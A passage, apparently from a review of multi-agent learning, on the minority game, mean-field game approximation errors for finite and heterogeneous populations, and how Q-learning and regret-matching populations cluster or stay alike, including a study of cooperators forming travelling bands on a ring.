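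Above the transition, σ² changes gradually as the bonus η rises from zero. Below it, even the smallest positive bonus cuts σ²/N by a finite amount, and where crowds had formed the drop can be several orders of magnitude. Without a bonus, the agents can drift among the many states in which H is zero. A slight preference for the current strategy selects states in which they stop switching. Marsili and colleagues calculated that the bonus also benefits the individual agent, whose payoff improves as its η rises towards 1 if the others' behaviour stays the same.

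Real history also becomes much more important once agents stop switching strategies, because it lets the game fall into a loop that random histories prevent. Each agent makes the same choice whenever a record recurs, so the game keeps revisiting only about √(2^m) of the possible records. The number of situations per agent becomes tiny, and in a very large population σ²/N falls almost to zero.

Economists often assume that traders take prices as given, because a single trader hardly affects them. In the minority game, this assumption is nearly true for each agent, but it still changes how the whole population behaves.

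### Agents that learn by reinforcement

Choosing the strategy with the most points is a crude form of reinforcement learning, in which agents repeat what has been rewarded. More recent work drops the fixed tables. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a version of the El Farol problem with Q-learning, where agents know the previous round's attendance and estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They coordinate as well as possible if their choices are moderately random and they value both past experience and future rewards. With too little randomness they get stuck in a partly coordinated state, and with too much they do worse than agents who toss a coin.

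At the optimum, most of these agents have developed a steady preference for going or staying at home. One "pathetic individual" keeps switching, which benefits everyone else. The differences that organise the group can therefore develop through play, even among agents with the same learning rule.

Some earlier learning agents suppressed crowds but still produced large, persistent fluctuations. The review attributes these fluctuations to the agents considering only their own past actions, which gave them too little information to coordinate. This explanation fits Cavagna's finding that agents need a shared signal.

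Mixing agents that have fixed strategies with Q-learners can also help. According to the review, *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation* (2025) found that resources were used best at a particular mixture of the two. Some of the Q-learners adopted momentum strategies like those in financial markets. These kept resources from lying idle for long, but gave the agents that used them lower long-run rewards.

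Agents can also coordinate without settling into different roles. The review describes a study in which each agent directly adjusted its probability of choosing each side, using only past payoffs. Each agent's choices remained nearly random, but the imbalance between the sides stayed small because the choices were weakly anticorrelated, meaning that two agents chose opposite sides slightly more often than by chance.

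The correlation can be very weak. If each agent chooses either side with equal probability and c is the average correlation between two agents' choices, then

σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)c

With 101 agents, an average pairwise correlation of c = −0.009 is enough to reduce σ²/N from 1 to 0.1. Any one agent's choices would look like coin tosses, and even two agents' choices would look almost independent. A mean-field equation that assumed independent choices would still predict σ²/N = 1, even though its error in the correlation between any two agents would average less than 0.01.

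## Mean-field games when players are few or unlike

Agents in the minority game choose between a few fixed strategies by keeping score. A mean-field game assumes far more capable agents, who work out the best response to everyone else. To keep the mathematics manageable, it also assumes that there are infinitely many agents, all alike. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, and separately Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, introduced these games in 2006 and 2007. Researchers have since used them to model crowds, traffic, epidemics and markets, where the agents are finite in number and differ from one another.

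### One player against a distribution

In an infinite population, no single player can change the overall distribution of behaviour, so it is enough to study one representative player. Call its rule for choosing actions a policy. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, define an equilibrium as a policy and a population distribution that meet two conditions:

- Optimality: the policy is the best response to the distribution.
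- Consistency: the distribution is the one that results when everybody uses the policy.

In a standard example, people choose where to put their towels on a beach. They want to be near an ice cream stall but away from crowds. If the beach runs from 0 to 1 and the stall is at s, a person at position a receives a payoff of −|a − s| − ln ξ(a), where ξ(a) is the density of people there. In equilibrium every occupied spot must be equally good, because otherwise people would move. The density is therefore proportional to e^(−|a − s|). With the stall in the middle, the density is 1.27 times the average at the stall and 0.77 times the average at either end.

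Someone alone on the beach would lie down next to the stall, so an individual-level description would predict that everybody lies there. If there are enough people, the mean-field game correctly predicts how they spread out.

When a game has many steps, one starts with a forecast of how the population will move and works backwards from the last step to find the best policy. One then works forwards from the first step to find how the population would move if every player followed that policy. The game is in equilibrium when this movement matches the forecast.

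To test how well such a solution works in a finite group, one can give its policy to N players and calculate each player's exploitability, which is the most that player could gain by switching policies while the others keep theirs. If it is zero for every player, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Exploitability measures incentives but does not predict what a group will do. Suppose that joining the riot in Granovetter's first crowd is worth the number of other rioters minus the person's own threshold, and staying out is worth nothing. If nobody riots, the person with threshold 0 would gain nothing by starting, and anyone else would be worse off joining. If all hundred riot, nobody would gain by stopping. Both outcomes therefore have zero exploitability, but Granovetter's rule leads only to the full riot.

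### Why the error usually shrinks as 1/√N

If 100 people each toss a coin, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 people, it differs by about half a point. The random error in the shares of a population of N people falls as 1/√N. If rewards change only gradually with those shares, the error in the rewards and the gain from exploiting it fall at least as fast.

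In a one-step game, the error can be even smaller. If rewards are linear in the shares, the random errors cancel on average, leaving only the player's own effect on the shares, which is of order 1/N.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out how much earlier errors can affect later ones over many steps. They assume that all players follow the same rules and affect one another only through the share of players in each state. Rewards and the chances of moving between states may depend on those shares, but cannot jump suddenly as the shares change.

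Let e(h) be the expected gap between the real shares and the mean-field shares after h steps. Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most some factor L and adds a new random error of at most c/√N, where c is a constant:

e(h+1) ≤ L e(h) + c/√N

Applying this repeatedly gives e(h) ≤ (1 + L + L² + … + L^h) c/√N. If L is below 1, old errors fade and the sum stays bounded, and the resulting upper bound on exploitability over a game of H steps is of order H²/√N. If L is 1, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the bound is of order H³/√N. If L is above 1, the gap can grow exponentially, and the bound is of order H²L^H/√N.

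Even a small error can matter. In the minority game, good coordination differs from coin-tossing only in deviations of order 1/√N from an even split.

### A game that amplifies small imbalances

Yardim and colleagues showed that the exponential limit is not too pessimistic by constructing a game in which the mean-field solution fails that quickly.

Every player starts on the left or the right, with equal probability. The game then repeats a round of two steps. In the first step, each player chooses action A or B. In the second, it collects a reward, and then everyone is assigned a side again at random. If a share x of the players was on the left, each player's chance of going left next is

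½ + 8(x − ½)

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. The players' choices have no effect on where they go.

In an infinite population, exactly half the players are always on each side. With a million players, the first split is typically off by about 0.05 percentage points, say 50.05% on the left. The rule multiplies this imbalance by eight each round, so the share on the left grows to about 50.4% after one round, 53.2% after two and 75.6% after three. After four rounds, everyone is on the left and stays there. New random errors appear in each round, but they are too small to reverse the trend once it is under way.

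The rewards turn this imbalance into a loss. Apart from small bonuses, a player who chose A earns the share of players on its own side, and a player who chose B earns the share on the opposite side, each divided by the share on the larger side. When the sides are equal, both actions earn 1. A small bonus for the less popular action makes an even mix of A and B the only mean-field equilibrium.

Once everybody is on one side, A earns 1 and B earns nothing. Players who follow the mean-field solution still choose B half the time and so earn about ½ per round, while a player who always chose A would earn 1. In a game of 100 steps with a million players, about 46 of the 50 rounds come after everyone has gathered on one side, so the exploitability is about 23 points out of a possible 50.

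Yardim and colleagues proved that in this game the exploitability is at least proportional to H unless N is at least of order 2^H. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million, and each further ten steps multiply it by about a thousand. These figures show how the requirement grows, not exact thresholds, because the theorem leaves the constants open. The explicit formula in the proof guarantees a loss only in games of more than 96 steps. But even a million players are too few to prevent a loss in this game at 20 steps. Everyone has typically gathered on one side for the last six of the ten rounds, a loss of about 3 points out of 10.

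Adding players delays the collapse only slightly. Eight billion players would typically all be on one side after six rounds, compared with four rounds for a million. An infinite population never collapses because it starts exactly at an unstable fixed point, like an evenly split population under the majority rule. Unlike the order in the cichlids, which disappears as the group grows, this order appears in a finite population of any size if the game lasts long enough.

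A better description and a good policy can both be simple. The number of players on the left in the next round depends only on the number there now, so an equation for that number, with random error included, predicts how the imbalance grows. Yardim and colleagues point out that in a long game some fixed policy has an average exploitability per step of at most about (log N)/H, and it follows from the rewards that always choosing A is such a policy. Although the players are identical and well mixed, the mean-field solution fails because it ignores chance.

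### Games without an end

Some games have no last step, and players discount later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In these games, the mean-field solution is a policy that stays the same over time, together with a population distribution that the policy leaves unchanged.

Yardim and colleagues show that exploitability is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N) if one step never widens the gap between two population distributions. Without this condition, exploitability can shrink much more slowly as N grows. In a variant of the left–right game, they prove a lower bound proportional to N^(log₂ γ) for γ above about 0.71.

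The exponent follows from how long an imbalance takes to grow. If it starts at about 1/√N and doubles every two steps, it becomes large after ½ log₂ N doublings, or log₂ N steps. By then, rewards are discounted to γ^(log₂ N) of their value, or N^(log₂ γ). Patient players suffer more because they still care about rewards that come after the population becomes lopsided.

| Discount factor | Increase in players needed to halve the lower bound |
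|---|---|
| 0.71 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 96 times |
| 0.99 | 2^69, or about 6 × 10²⁰ times |

The first row matches the usual 1/√N. As γ approaches 1, the lower bound stops falling with N altogether.

These are worst cases, and the rule that multiplies imbalances by eight is unusually steep. They do not apply when players' movements don't depend on what the rest of the population does, though their rewards still may, for example because a place is crowded. This is a common assumption in games with a fixed number of steps. Under it, the factor L is at most 1, and the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the game. For endless games, it is enough that no step widens the gap between two distributions. Whether a modeller can trust a mean-field solution therefore depends on how strongly the population's next state depends on its present one, as well as on the number of players.

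### Finding the equilibrium

A mean-field solution can be hard to compute even when it would be accurate. Yardim and colleagues proved that solving mean-field games is in general PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games. Computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

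One proof encodes a two-player game as a mean-field game with two steps. Half the population represents the first player and half the second. In the first step, each member picks one of its player's strategies. In the second, it earns the average payoff of that strategy against the mix of strategies in the other half. At equilibrium, the mixes in the two halves form a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. A fast method for solving all such mean-field games would therefore also solve all two-player games quickly.

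In this construction, the rewards are linear in the shares, and the population does not affect how any player moves. The result leaves open whether fast methods can find approximate solutions to games with linear rewards. With more complicated rewards, even reaching a certain fixed accuracy is PPAD-complete. In infinite-horizon games, finding a distribution that a given policy leaves unchanged is also PPAD-complete, even without trying to improve the policy.

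The condition that guarantees accuracy therefore does not make the equilibrium easy to find, so researchers often add a monotonicity condition. This roughly means that places become less attractive as they become more crowded, as on the beach. If movement also does not depend on the population, several algorithms converge to the equilibrium.

### Players who differ

Economists often model a varied population as one representative agent with average characteristics. In *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, Cont and Hu (2025) worked out how much error this can introduce and when it is better to use several groups.

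Their method sorts N players into groups and replaces the members of each group with identical players, for example by averaging their costs. It then treats each group as infinitely large and solves the resulting mean-field game. Each real player uses the policy found for its group. Cont and Hu proved that if the mean-field game is solved exactly,

average exploitability ≤ finite-population error + heterogeneity error

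The finite-population error comes from treating each group as infinite, so it is larger for small groups. The heterogeneity error comes from treating a group's members as identical. It depends on how far their actual rewards and chances of moving differ from those in the group's model, and adding players who vary just as much does not remove it.

In one of their examples, firms in a market decide how much to produce and how much raw material to order, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose half the firms pay more for raw material than the other half. A modeller can treat the firms as one group with the average cost or as two groups with the correct costs. Using two groups removes the heterogeneity error, but each group has half as many members, so the bound on the finite-population error is √2 times as large.

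To see the trade-off, suppose that the finite-population error is 1/√N with one group and that averaging the costs adds 0.02. (These numbers are only for illustration, as the real constants depend on the market.)

| Number of firms | Error bound with one group | Error bound with two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 + 0.020 = 0.120 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 + 0.020 = 0.030 | 0.014 |

The two options have equally good guarantees at about 430 firms. With fewer firms, the model with the wrong costs has the better guarantee. A larger difference in costs lowers this threshold, and a more uneven mix of the two types usually raises it.

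Players often differ by degrees, so they form no natural groups. Cont and Hu show that if a trait is spread evenly across a large population, the heterogeneity error falls in proportion to 1/K when the population is split into K well-chosen groups. With N players in equal-sized groups and finitely many states and actions, the finite-population error is proportional to √(K/N). If both constants of proportionality are 1, the total error bound is smallest at K = (4N)^(1/3). The best number of groups is then 20 for 2,000 players, with a bound of 0.15, and 200 for two million players, with a bound of 0.015. A thousand times as many players therefore reduce the bound only tenfold, compared with about 32-fold if the players were identical.

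When states and actions are continuous, the bound can fall even more slowly. In very large populations with a fixed number of groups, almost all the remaining error comes from differences between players in the same group. The best grouping then minimises the squared distance between players' traits and their group's average, as in K-means clustering.

This result compares guaranteed upper limits on exploitability, so the grouping with the lowest limit may not have the lowest actual exploitability. The result also concerns the average player. An average exploitability of 0.01 among 10,000 players could mean that 9,900 have nothing to gain and 100 could each gain a full point.

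Even so, dividing the error is useful because the two parts need different remedies. Larger crowds would make the mean-field prediction more reliable in Granovetter's city, but they would not improve the predictions of a model that gave everyone the average threshold.

### Players who meet different people

Grouping players by their traits does not cover differences in whom they meet. Graphon games do this by replacing a large network with a function. Give each player a label u between 0 and 1, and let W(u, v) be the strength of the connection between players with labels u and v. This function is the graphon. If x(v) is the action of players with label v, a player with label u responds to

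z(u) = ∫ W(u, v) x(v) dv

instead of the average for the whole population. In equilibrium, each label's action is the best response to its own z(u), and together these actions produce the same z(u) again.

Suppose people spend time on a shared hobby, and the best number of hours for person u is 1 + ½z(u). Let W(u, v) = uv, so that people with high labels have stronger connections, especially to one another. Then z(u) = cu, where c = ∫ v x(v) dv. Substituting x(v) = 1 + ½cv gives c = ½ + c/6, so c = 0.6 and x(u) = 1 + 0.3u. The least connected people spend 1 hour and the most connected spend 1.3 hours.

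The average strength of a connection is ¼. A mean-field game that gave everyone this average strength would predict 1.14 hours for each person. That is close to the true average of 1.15 hours, but it leaves out the differences between people.

A graphon game is an ordinary mean-field game if W is the same for every pair, and a game with several groups if W is constant within blocks. A graphon model starts with a known pattern of interaction and may use groups to approximate it. Cont and Hu note that their method works in the opposite direction, starting with a finite game and choosing the groups that give the best error bound.

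Graphons suit dense networks, in which a player's number of neighbours grows with the population. In Nowak and May's grid, each player has eight neighbours however large the grid is. As the grid grows, the fraction of possible links that exist falls towards zero, so the limiting graphon is zero everywhere. The averaging behind the mean-field approximation also fails, because an average over eight neighbours has a random error of about 1/√8, whatever the population size.

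### Players who act at different times

Most mean-field games assume that everyone acts at every step, but drivers and networked computers act at different times. One earlier method for learning agents summarised the population by its average action, which is undefined when some agents take no action. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, instead uses the share of agents in each state, since an idle agent still has a state.

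If B of the N agents act at a given step, the expected new shares are an average of those produced by the policy, with weight B/N, and those produced by a separate rule for idle agents, with weight 1 − B/N. Yang proves that exploitability is at most C/√N for any B that meets a stability condition, where the constant C does not depend on B. The condition again limits how strongly the population's present state can affect its next one. If idle agents stay where they are, the condition depends only on the rule for agents who act.

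The constant C also depends on the number of steps, which equals the number of agents when they choose one at a time. In that case the theorem alone does not guarantee that the error falls as 1/√N, but Yang's simulations suggest that it does. The gap between predicted and actual shares fell from 0.019 for 50 agents to 0.003 for 2,000, which is almost exactly what 1/√N implies.

In these simulations, each agent chose one of five resources, worth 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and earned that value minus the square of the share of agents using the same resource. In the mean-field equilibrium for simultaneous choices, five-eighths of the agents choose the best resource and three-eighths the second best, and everyone earns 1.109. In groups of 100, agents using Yang's learning method earned between 1.109 and 1.158, whether they chose one at a time, in batches or all together.

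Agents who took whatever looked best at the time earned 1.107 when they chose one at a time, because each could see where the earlier ones had gone. When all hundred chose at once, they all took the best resource and earned 0.5 each, like people at El Farol who share one forecast. A rule that works well when agents take turns can therefore fail when they act at the same time, even if the agents and rewards are the same.

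Yang still assumes that all agents follow one shared policy. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, show why this matters when the number of players is finite. If the others use different policies, a player who knows only its own state and the share of players in each state may no longer face a standard single-agent decision problem. For example, if one of two other players changes sides often and the other rarely does, knowing that one is on the left and one is on the right is not enough to predict the next split, because the split also depends on which player is on which side.

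## Learning agents with separate experience

In most mean-field games, all players use the same policy. Agents that learn independently rarely start with the same policy, because each has had different experience. Some learning rules make these agents alike over time and others keep them different, which affects how much information an equation for the population must include.

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. When it takes an action and receives a reward r, it moves its estimate q for that action part of the way towards the reward:

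q ← q + α(r − q)

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, a reward of 8 moves an estimate of 5 to 5.3. The agent updates only the estimate for the action it tried.

Regret matching uses more information. After each round, the agent works out what every action would have earned, including those it did not take. Its regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what its own policy earned. The agent averages these regrets over all rounds so far and favours the actions with the highest averages.

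Under both rules, agents commonly turn these numbers into choices with softmax, picking action a with probability proportional to e^(λR(a)). Here R(a) is the average regret for the action (or, in Q-learning, its estimated value), and λ measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. With two actions, A and B, the choice probabilities depend only on the gap G = R(A) − R(B), and the agent picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λG)).

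### A population as a moving density

In a large population of regret-matching agents with two actions, if all agents face the same average opponents, the latest payoff difference between the actions, g, is the same for every agent. Each agent has its own average of this difference over t rounds, G. One more round moves G about 1/t of the way to g, so G changes at a rate of (g − G)/t.

Let p(G, t) be the density of agents with gap G. Agents do not appear or disappear, so the number in any small range of G changes only when agents move in or out at its ends. This gives the continuity equation, which physicists also use for flowing fluids:

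∂p/∂t = −∂/∂G [p(g − G)/t]

In *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) derived a version for any number of actions and for several populations in a network, where agents play against members of neighbouring populations. It is a mean-field theory, but it keeps the differences between agents.

These differences matter because softmax is nonlinear. The stag hunt, a standard coordination game, shows this with very few agents. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A stag hunter gets 4 if the other also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. A hare hunter gets 2 if the other hunts stag and 1 if the other also hunts hare. When a share x of partners hunts stag, the average payoff is 4x for stag and 1 + x for hare. The difference is g = 3x − 1, so stag is the better choice if more than a third of partners choose it.

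Suppose two groups of two agents play each other with λ = 10, and each agent responds to the other group's average play. If every agent starts with a gap of −0.1, which favours hare, each hunts stag 27% of the time. That is less than a third, so g is negative (−0.19), the gaps fall further, and all four agents end up hunting hare.

Suppose one agent in each group starts with a gap of −1 and the other with a gap of 0.8. The mean gap is still −0.1. But one agent almost never hunts stag and the other almost always does, so the group hunts stag half the time and g is 0.5. If the starting gaps count as ten rounds of experience, ten more rounds bring them to about −0.25 and 0.65. Twenty rounds after that, both gaps are positive, and the groups settle on stag.

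These two starts have the same mean gap, so an equation for the mean gap alone predicts the same outcome for both. The average threshold is not enough to predict how Granovetter's crowds behave for the same reason, since an average omits how the individual values are distributed.

Hu and colleagues correct the mean equation by adding half the curvature of the response at the mean, multiplied by the variance. This works well when agents are nearly alike but can fail when they differ widely. With gaps of −0.15 and −0.05, the agents hunt stag 28.0% of the time on average, compared with 26.9% for two agents at the mean, and the correction accounts for the 1.1-point difference. With gaps of −1 and 0.8, the correction would add 368 percentage points to a probability.

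### Why regret-matching agents become alike

Hu and colleagues' central theorem is that the variance of regrets within a population falls as 1/t² for any game and any starting regrets. The typical difference between two agents' regrets therefore falls as 1/t. In the stag hunt, the two agents in each group started 1.8 apart and were 0.9 apart once their experience had doubled.

The reason is short. Let D be the difference between two agents' gaps. Both gaps move 1/t of the way towards the same g, so g cancels:

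D(t+1) = (1 − 1/t) D(t)

New rounds add nothing to the gap between two agents, and they reduce the weight of what each agent started with. This is true of every pair, so the density of gaps narrows without changing shape. The whole density at any time can therefore be reconstructed from its starting shape and its current mean.

At this point, the published proof simplifies by giving every agent the population's average regret in each round, but agents measure regret against their own policies, which differ. Suppose hunting stag yields a payoff 0.5 higher than hunting hare in some round. An agent that always hunts stag has a regret of 0 for stag and −0.5 for hare, while an agent that always hunts hare has a regret of 0.5 for stag and 0 for hare. The two agents' regrets differ, although for both of them the regret for stag is 0.5 higher than the regret for hare.

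That is enough for softmax, because it depends only on the gaps. The agents' policies become alike, and so do their regrets, though a little more slowly, with differences that shrink at worst in proportion to (ln t)/t. But Hu and colleagues also apply the theorem to the original form of regret matching, which picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. That rule depends on more than the gaps, so it needs a separate argument.

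### What keeps learners different

Over time, a regret-matching agent's gap approaches the average payoff difference it has faced. Agents become alike only if these averages agree.

Agents with local partners need not agree. On a grid, a player inside a cluster of cooperators and one at its edge can face different neighbours in every round, so new experience keeps them different.

Differing payoffs have a similar effect. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to some hunters and only 3 to others, for whom g is 2x − 1. When 40% of partners hunt stag, the first type gains 0.2 by choosing stag and the second loses 0.2, so the two types can disagree about what to do even if they share every experience.

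Private observations do less damage, at least under regret matching. If each agent sees one random partner per round instead of the average, some agents will have better luck than others. Averaging over t rounds still shrinks the differences due to luck, but only as 1/√t. After 100 rounds, they are about a tenth as large as after one round, whereas an initial difference would have shrunk to about a hundredth.

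Q-learning with a fixed learning rate α never fully averages out random variation in rewards, because the latest reward always has weight α in the estimate. Suppose an agent repeats one action and its rewards vary independently with variance s². In the long run, the variance V of its estimate satisfies V = (1 − α)²V + α²s², so V = αs²/(2 − α). With α = 0.4, V is a quarter of s². Hu and colleagues note that earlier studies of Q-learning populations generally found lasting differences between agents.

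A simple equation can predict the average behaviour of Q-learners. In *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Hua and Liu (2026) simulated Q-learners on four kinds of network. The agents shared a resource that grew when enough of them cooperated, and its level affected their payoffs. A continuity equation for the density of the agents' Q-values predicted the cooperation rate with a typical error of about one percentage point. The error generally fell as the population grew and as the average number of neighbours rose from 4 to 16. It was most visible on the network that linked agents close together in space.

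This equation leaves out randomness and gives every agent the population's average probability of trying each action. It predicts that all agents will come to hold the same estimates. It can therefore predict the average correctly but get the spread wrong. Wang and colleagues did not use the spread to judge the equation's accuracy.

### Lasting effects of differences that disappear

Differences between agents can determine where a population ends up even if those differences later vanish. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023) studied agents that form beliefs from past play about how often their opponents choose each action, and respond using softmax. When payoffs are linear, as in the stag hunt, this is nearly the same as regret matching, because the average payoff difference over past rounds equals the payoff difference against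 the opponents' average past play. As this similarity suggests, differences in belief also die out as 1/t.

The stag hunt above uses their payoffs. In their simulations, agents initially believed, on average, that an opponent had a 30% chance of hunting stag. The population settled on hare when these beliefs varied little between agents, and on stag when they varied a lot. Greater variety also widened the range of average beliefs from which the population reached stag, the better outcome for everyone.

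The paper concludes that varied beliefs help populations coordinate on good outcomes, but this depends on the game. A wide spread of beliefs pushes average play towards an even split between stag and hare. That helps when stag is worthwhile as long as a third of partners choose it. If stag required two-thirds, the same spread could push a population that was about to settle on stag towards hare.

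Both papers prove that in competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agents reach a single quantal response equilibrium regardless of their starting beliefs. In this state, the agents' softmax choices produce the same payoffs that lead to those choices.

Outside such special classes of games, learning may never settle. In *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games*, Galla and Farmer (2013) had two players learn games with many possible moves and randomly drawn payoffs. The players scored moves by past payoffs, gradually forgot older payoffs, and chose by softmax. Some games led to a single fixed point, and others had a huge number. But when the players' interests conflicted and their memories were long, play was often chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grew until later moves looked random.

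Agents in a population can become alike even when the population's learning is chaotic. In the regret-matching paper, Hu and colleagues show that once a population's members are alike, their shared policy follows a Q-learning equation in which time is measured as log t. Galla and Farmer's rule leads to an equation of the same form. Two agents in one population can therefore become alike because they experience the same history, while two copies of the whole system that start slightly apart have completely different histories. A chaotic history is a good candidate for weak emergence in Bedau's sense, since the only known way to determine it is to run the learning step by step.

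### Bands of cooperators on a ring

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied learners with local partners, differing payoffs and private observations all at once. They placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches, an average of ten agents per patch. Cooperators produce a resource that everyone consumes, and the resource spreads slowly to neighbouring patches. On a patch with resource level φ and n agents, a cooperator earns 7φ − 1 − n/20 per unit of time and a defector earns 6φ − n/20. The 1 is subtracted for producing the resource and the n/20 for crowding.

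Agents never change type. They learn only whether to stay, move left or move right, using a fuller version of Q-learning in which the estimated value of an action also includes the value of the situation it leads to. Each agent keeps a separate table of estimates for the three actions in each of 729 situations, defined by how rich and crowded its own patch is and how the two neighbouring patches compare. After 200 training episodes, or about 80,000 decisions per agent, Zhang and Zhao froze the tables and watched how the agents moved.

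| Who learns (cooperators' rate, defectors' rate) | Clustering of cooperators | Runs with travelling bands | Crowding cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 0.9 | 0 of 10 | 352 | 2,199 |
| Defectors only (0, 0.05) | 0.9 | 0 of 10 | 344 | 2,205 |
| Cooperators only (0.05, 0) | 24.7 | 0 of 10 | 858 | 1,759 |
| Both (0.05, 0.05) | 7.9 | 0 of 10 | 576 | 1,977 |
| Both (0.2, 0.05) | 14.7 | 10 of 10 | 777 | 1,783 |
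| Both (0.05, 0.0125) | 22.6 | 10 of 10 | 967 | 1,599 |

Clustering is the variance in the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean. This ratio is about 1 when agents are placed at random. Welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs.

Learning cooperators gathered in clusters. At the two settings where they learned four times as fast as defectors, the clusters became bands that circled the ring at about one patch per unit of time. A description that gave every patch the average of ten agents would miss both the clusters and the bands, and would put welfare at about 2,230 regardless of the learning rates.

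Crowding, more than the bands themselves, explains the loss of welfare. Cooperators that learned alone never formed bands, yet their populations did slightly worse than those in one of the two settings with bands. Cooperators produce the same total wherever they stand, and agents consume nearly all of it, so moving mostly changes who gets the resource. But the total loss from crowding on a patch rises with the square of the number of agents there. Twenty agents lose 10 in total if they split evenly between two patches, and 20 if they all share one.

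When only cooperators learned, they moved to richer patches. The average resource level around them rose from 0.70 to 0.85, but their average payoff fell from 3.38 to 3.23 because so many others had made the same move.

### Replacing what the agents learned

To find out what caused the clusters, Zhang and Zhao recorded the moves of cooperators that had learned alone and pooled them into one rule for all cooperators. The rule depends only on how rich the agent's patch is and whether exactly one neighbouring patch is richer. On a poor patch with one richer neighbour, for example, agents move towards the richer patch 71% of the time and away from it 8% of the time.

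Clustering was 27.3 with this shared rule and 24.6 with the private tables in the same tests. When Zhang and Zhao made agents equally likely to move towards or away from the richer patch, clustering fell to about 1 in all 50 test runs, and welfare returned to the level of random movement. The clusters therefore depend on a preference for richer patches and do not require cooperators to differ from one another.

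The effect of the defectors is harder to predict, because whether they increase or reduce clustering depends on their partners as well as on their own tables. Zhang and Zhao took defectors that had learned alongside cooperators at equal rates and compared them with defectors that moved at random. The trained defectors reduced clustering from 11.0 to 7.9 among the cooperators they had trained with. Among cooperators that had learned alone, they raised clustering from 24.7 to 45.6 and reduced welfare from 1,759 to 883.

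Unlike clusters, bands need a shared direction of movement. Left and right are equivalent on the ring, and in the table's 20 runs with bands, the bands moved one way in 12 runs and the other way in 8. Within each run, however, most agents favoured the same direction. Across 50 runs with bands at various learning rates, 96% of cooperators and 86% of defectors moved more often with the band than against it. They favoured the same direction even when everything they could observe was identical on both sides.

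Zhang and Zhao removed this left-right bias with a mirror test. Half the time, each agent looked up the mirror image of what it saw in its table, then made the mirror image of the move listed there. Agents still responded to richer patches, but any general preference for left or right cancelled out. In 100 new runs at the two settings that had produced bands, the number of runs with bands fell from 99 to 2. Clustering fell slightly at the lower learning rates (from 22.6 to 20.9) and by about half at the higher ones (from 14.8 to 7.3).

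Mirroring also makes agents less predictable, which might alone explain why the bands stopped. To test this, Zhang and Zhao kept the original tables and added random moves until these changed about a third of decisions, as mirroring had. Only 8 of the 100 runs still had bands, but the clusters had nearly disappeared too, with clustering down to 3.0 and 2.5. With fewer random moves, 84 runs still had bands, even though clustering was already below its level in the mirror test. Randomness therefore breaks up clusters before it stops bands, while mirroring stopped the bands without removing the clusters. This makes the shared direction the more likely cause of travel, although the test matched only how often decisions changed, not which ones.

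The bands depend mainly on the cooperators' lean. Mirroring only the defectors left bands in all 100 runs, while mirroring only the cooperators left them in 44.

Once training is over, a short description of the agents is enough to reproduce the bands. The agents' private tables contain about 1.4 million estimates in total. Zhang and Zhao replaced them with two shared rules, one for cooperators and one for defectors. Each rule gives the probabilities of the three moves in 27 situations. Bands still formed in 49 of the 50 runs that originally had them. Reproducing the bands still requires tracking the agents' positions on the ring, and the rules must include the direction that the population happened to adopt in training.

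### Training length and a charge for crowding

Bands do not always form when cooperators learn four times as fast as defectors. In a wider search, Zhang and Zhao found bands in at least half of the runs only when cooperators learned at least twice as fast as defectors and the defectors' learning rate was at most 0.1. No run had bands when cooperators learned as fast as defectors or more slowly. The reason faster cooperators tend to adopt a shared direction remains unexplained.

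These limits also change as training continues. Bands were almost absent after 50 episodes. After 800 episodes, with the defectors' rate at 0.05, bands appeared in at most two runs in ten at every cooperators' rate tested, including rates at which nearly all runs had bands after 200 episodes.

Zhang and Zhao then trained a few populations for 1,600 episodes and tested them every 20 episodes. With learning rates of 0.05 and 0.0125, bands appeared in most tests after episode 200, and each of the five populations reversed direction once. With rates of 0.2 and 0.05, bands appeared and disappeared, and changed direction several times. Both pairs of rates have a ratio of four to one, so the ratio does not determine whether bands last.

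Equal-rate learners almost never formed bands, but their clusters kept growing. At episode 200, their welfare was higher than that of populations in which only cooperators learned, but by the end it had fallen to 1,587, below the other populations' 1,731. The loss relative to random movement was more consistent than this ranking and appeared in every test from episode 20 onwards.

As in Grauwin and colleagues' model of segregation, the agents ignore the harm they do to their new neighbours. Through crowding, an agent on a patch with n occupants lowers the payoff of each of the other n − 1 by 1/20. Zhang and Zhao therefore subtracted (n − 1)/20 from each agent's reward during training, but still measured welfare by the original payoffs.

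| Who learns (cooperators' rate, defectors' rate) | Welfare without the charge | Welfare with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators only (0.05, 0) | 1,759 | 2,038 |
| Both (0.05, 0.05) | 1,977 | 2,203 |
| Both (0.2, 0.05) | 1,783 | 2,176 |
| Both (0.05, 0.0125) | 1,599 | 2,193 |
| Both (0.2, 0.00625) | 781 | 1,617 |

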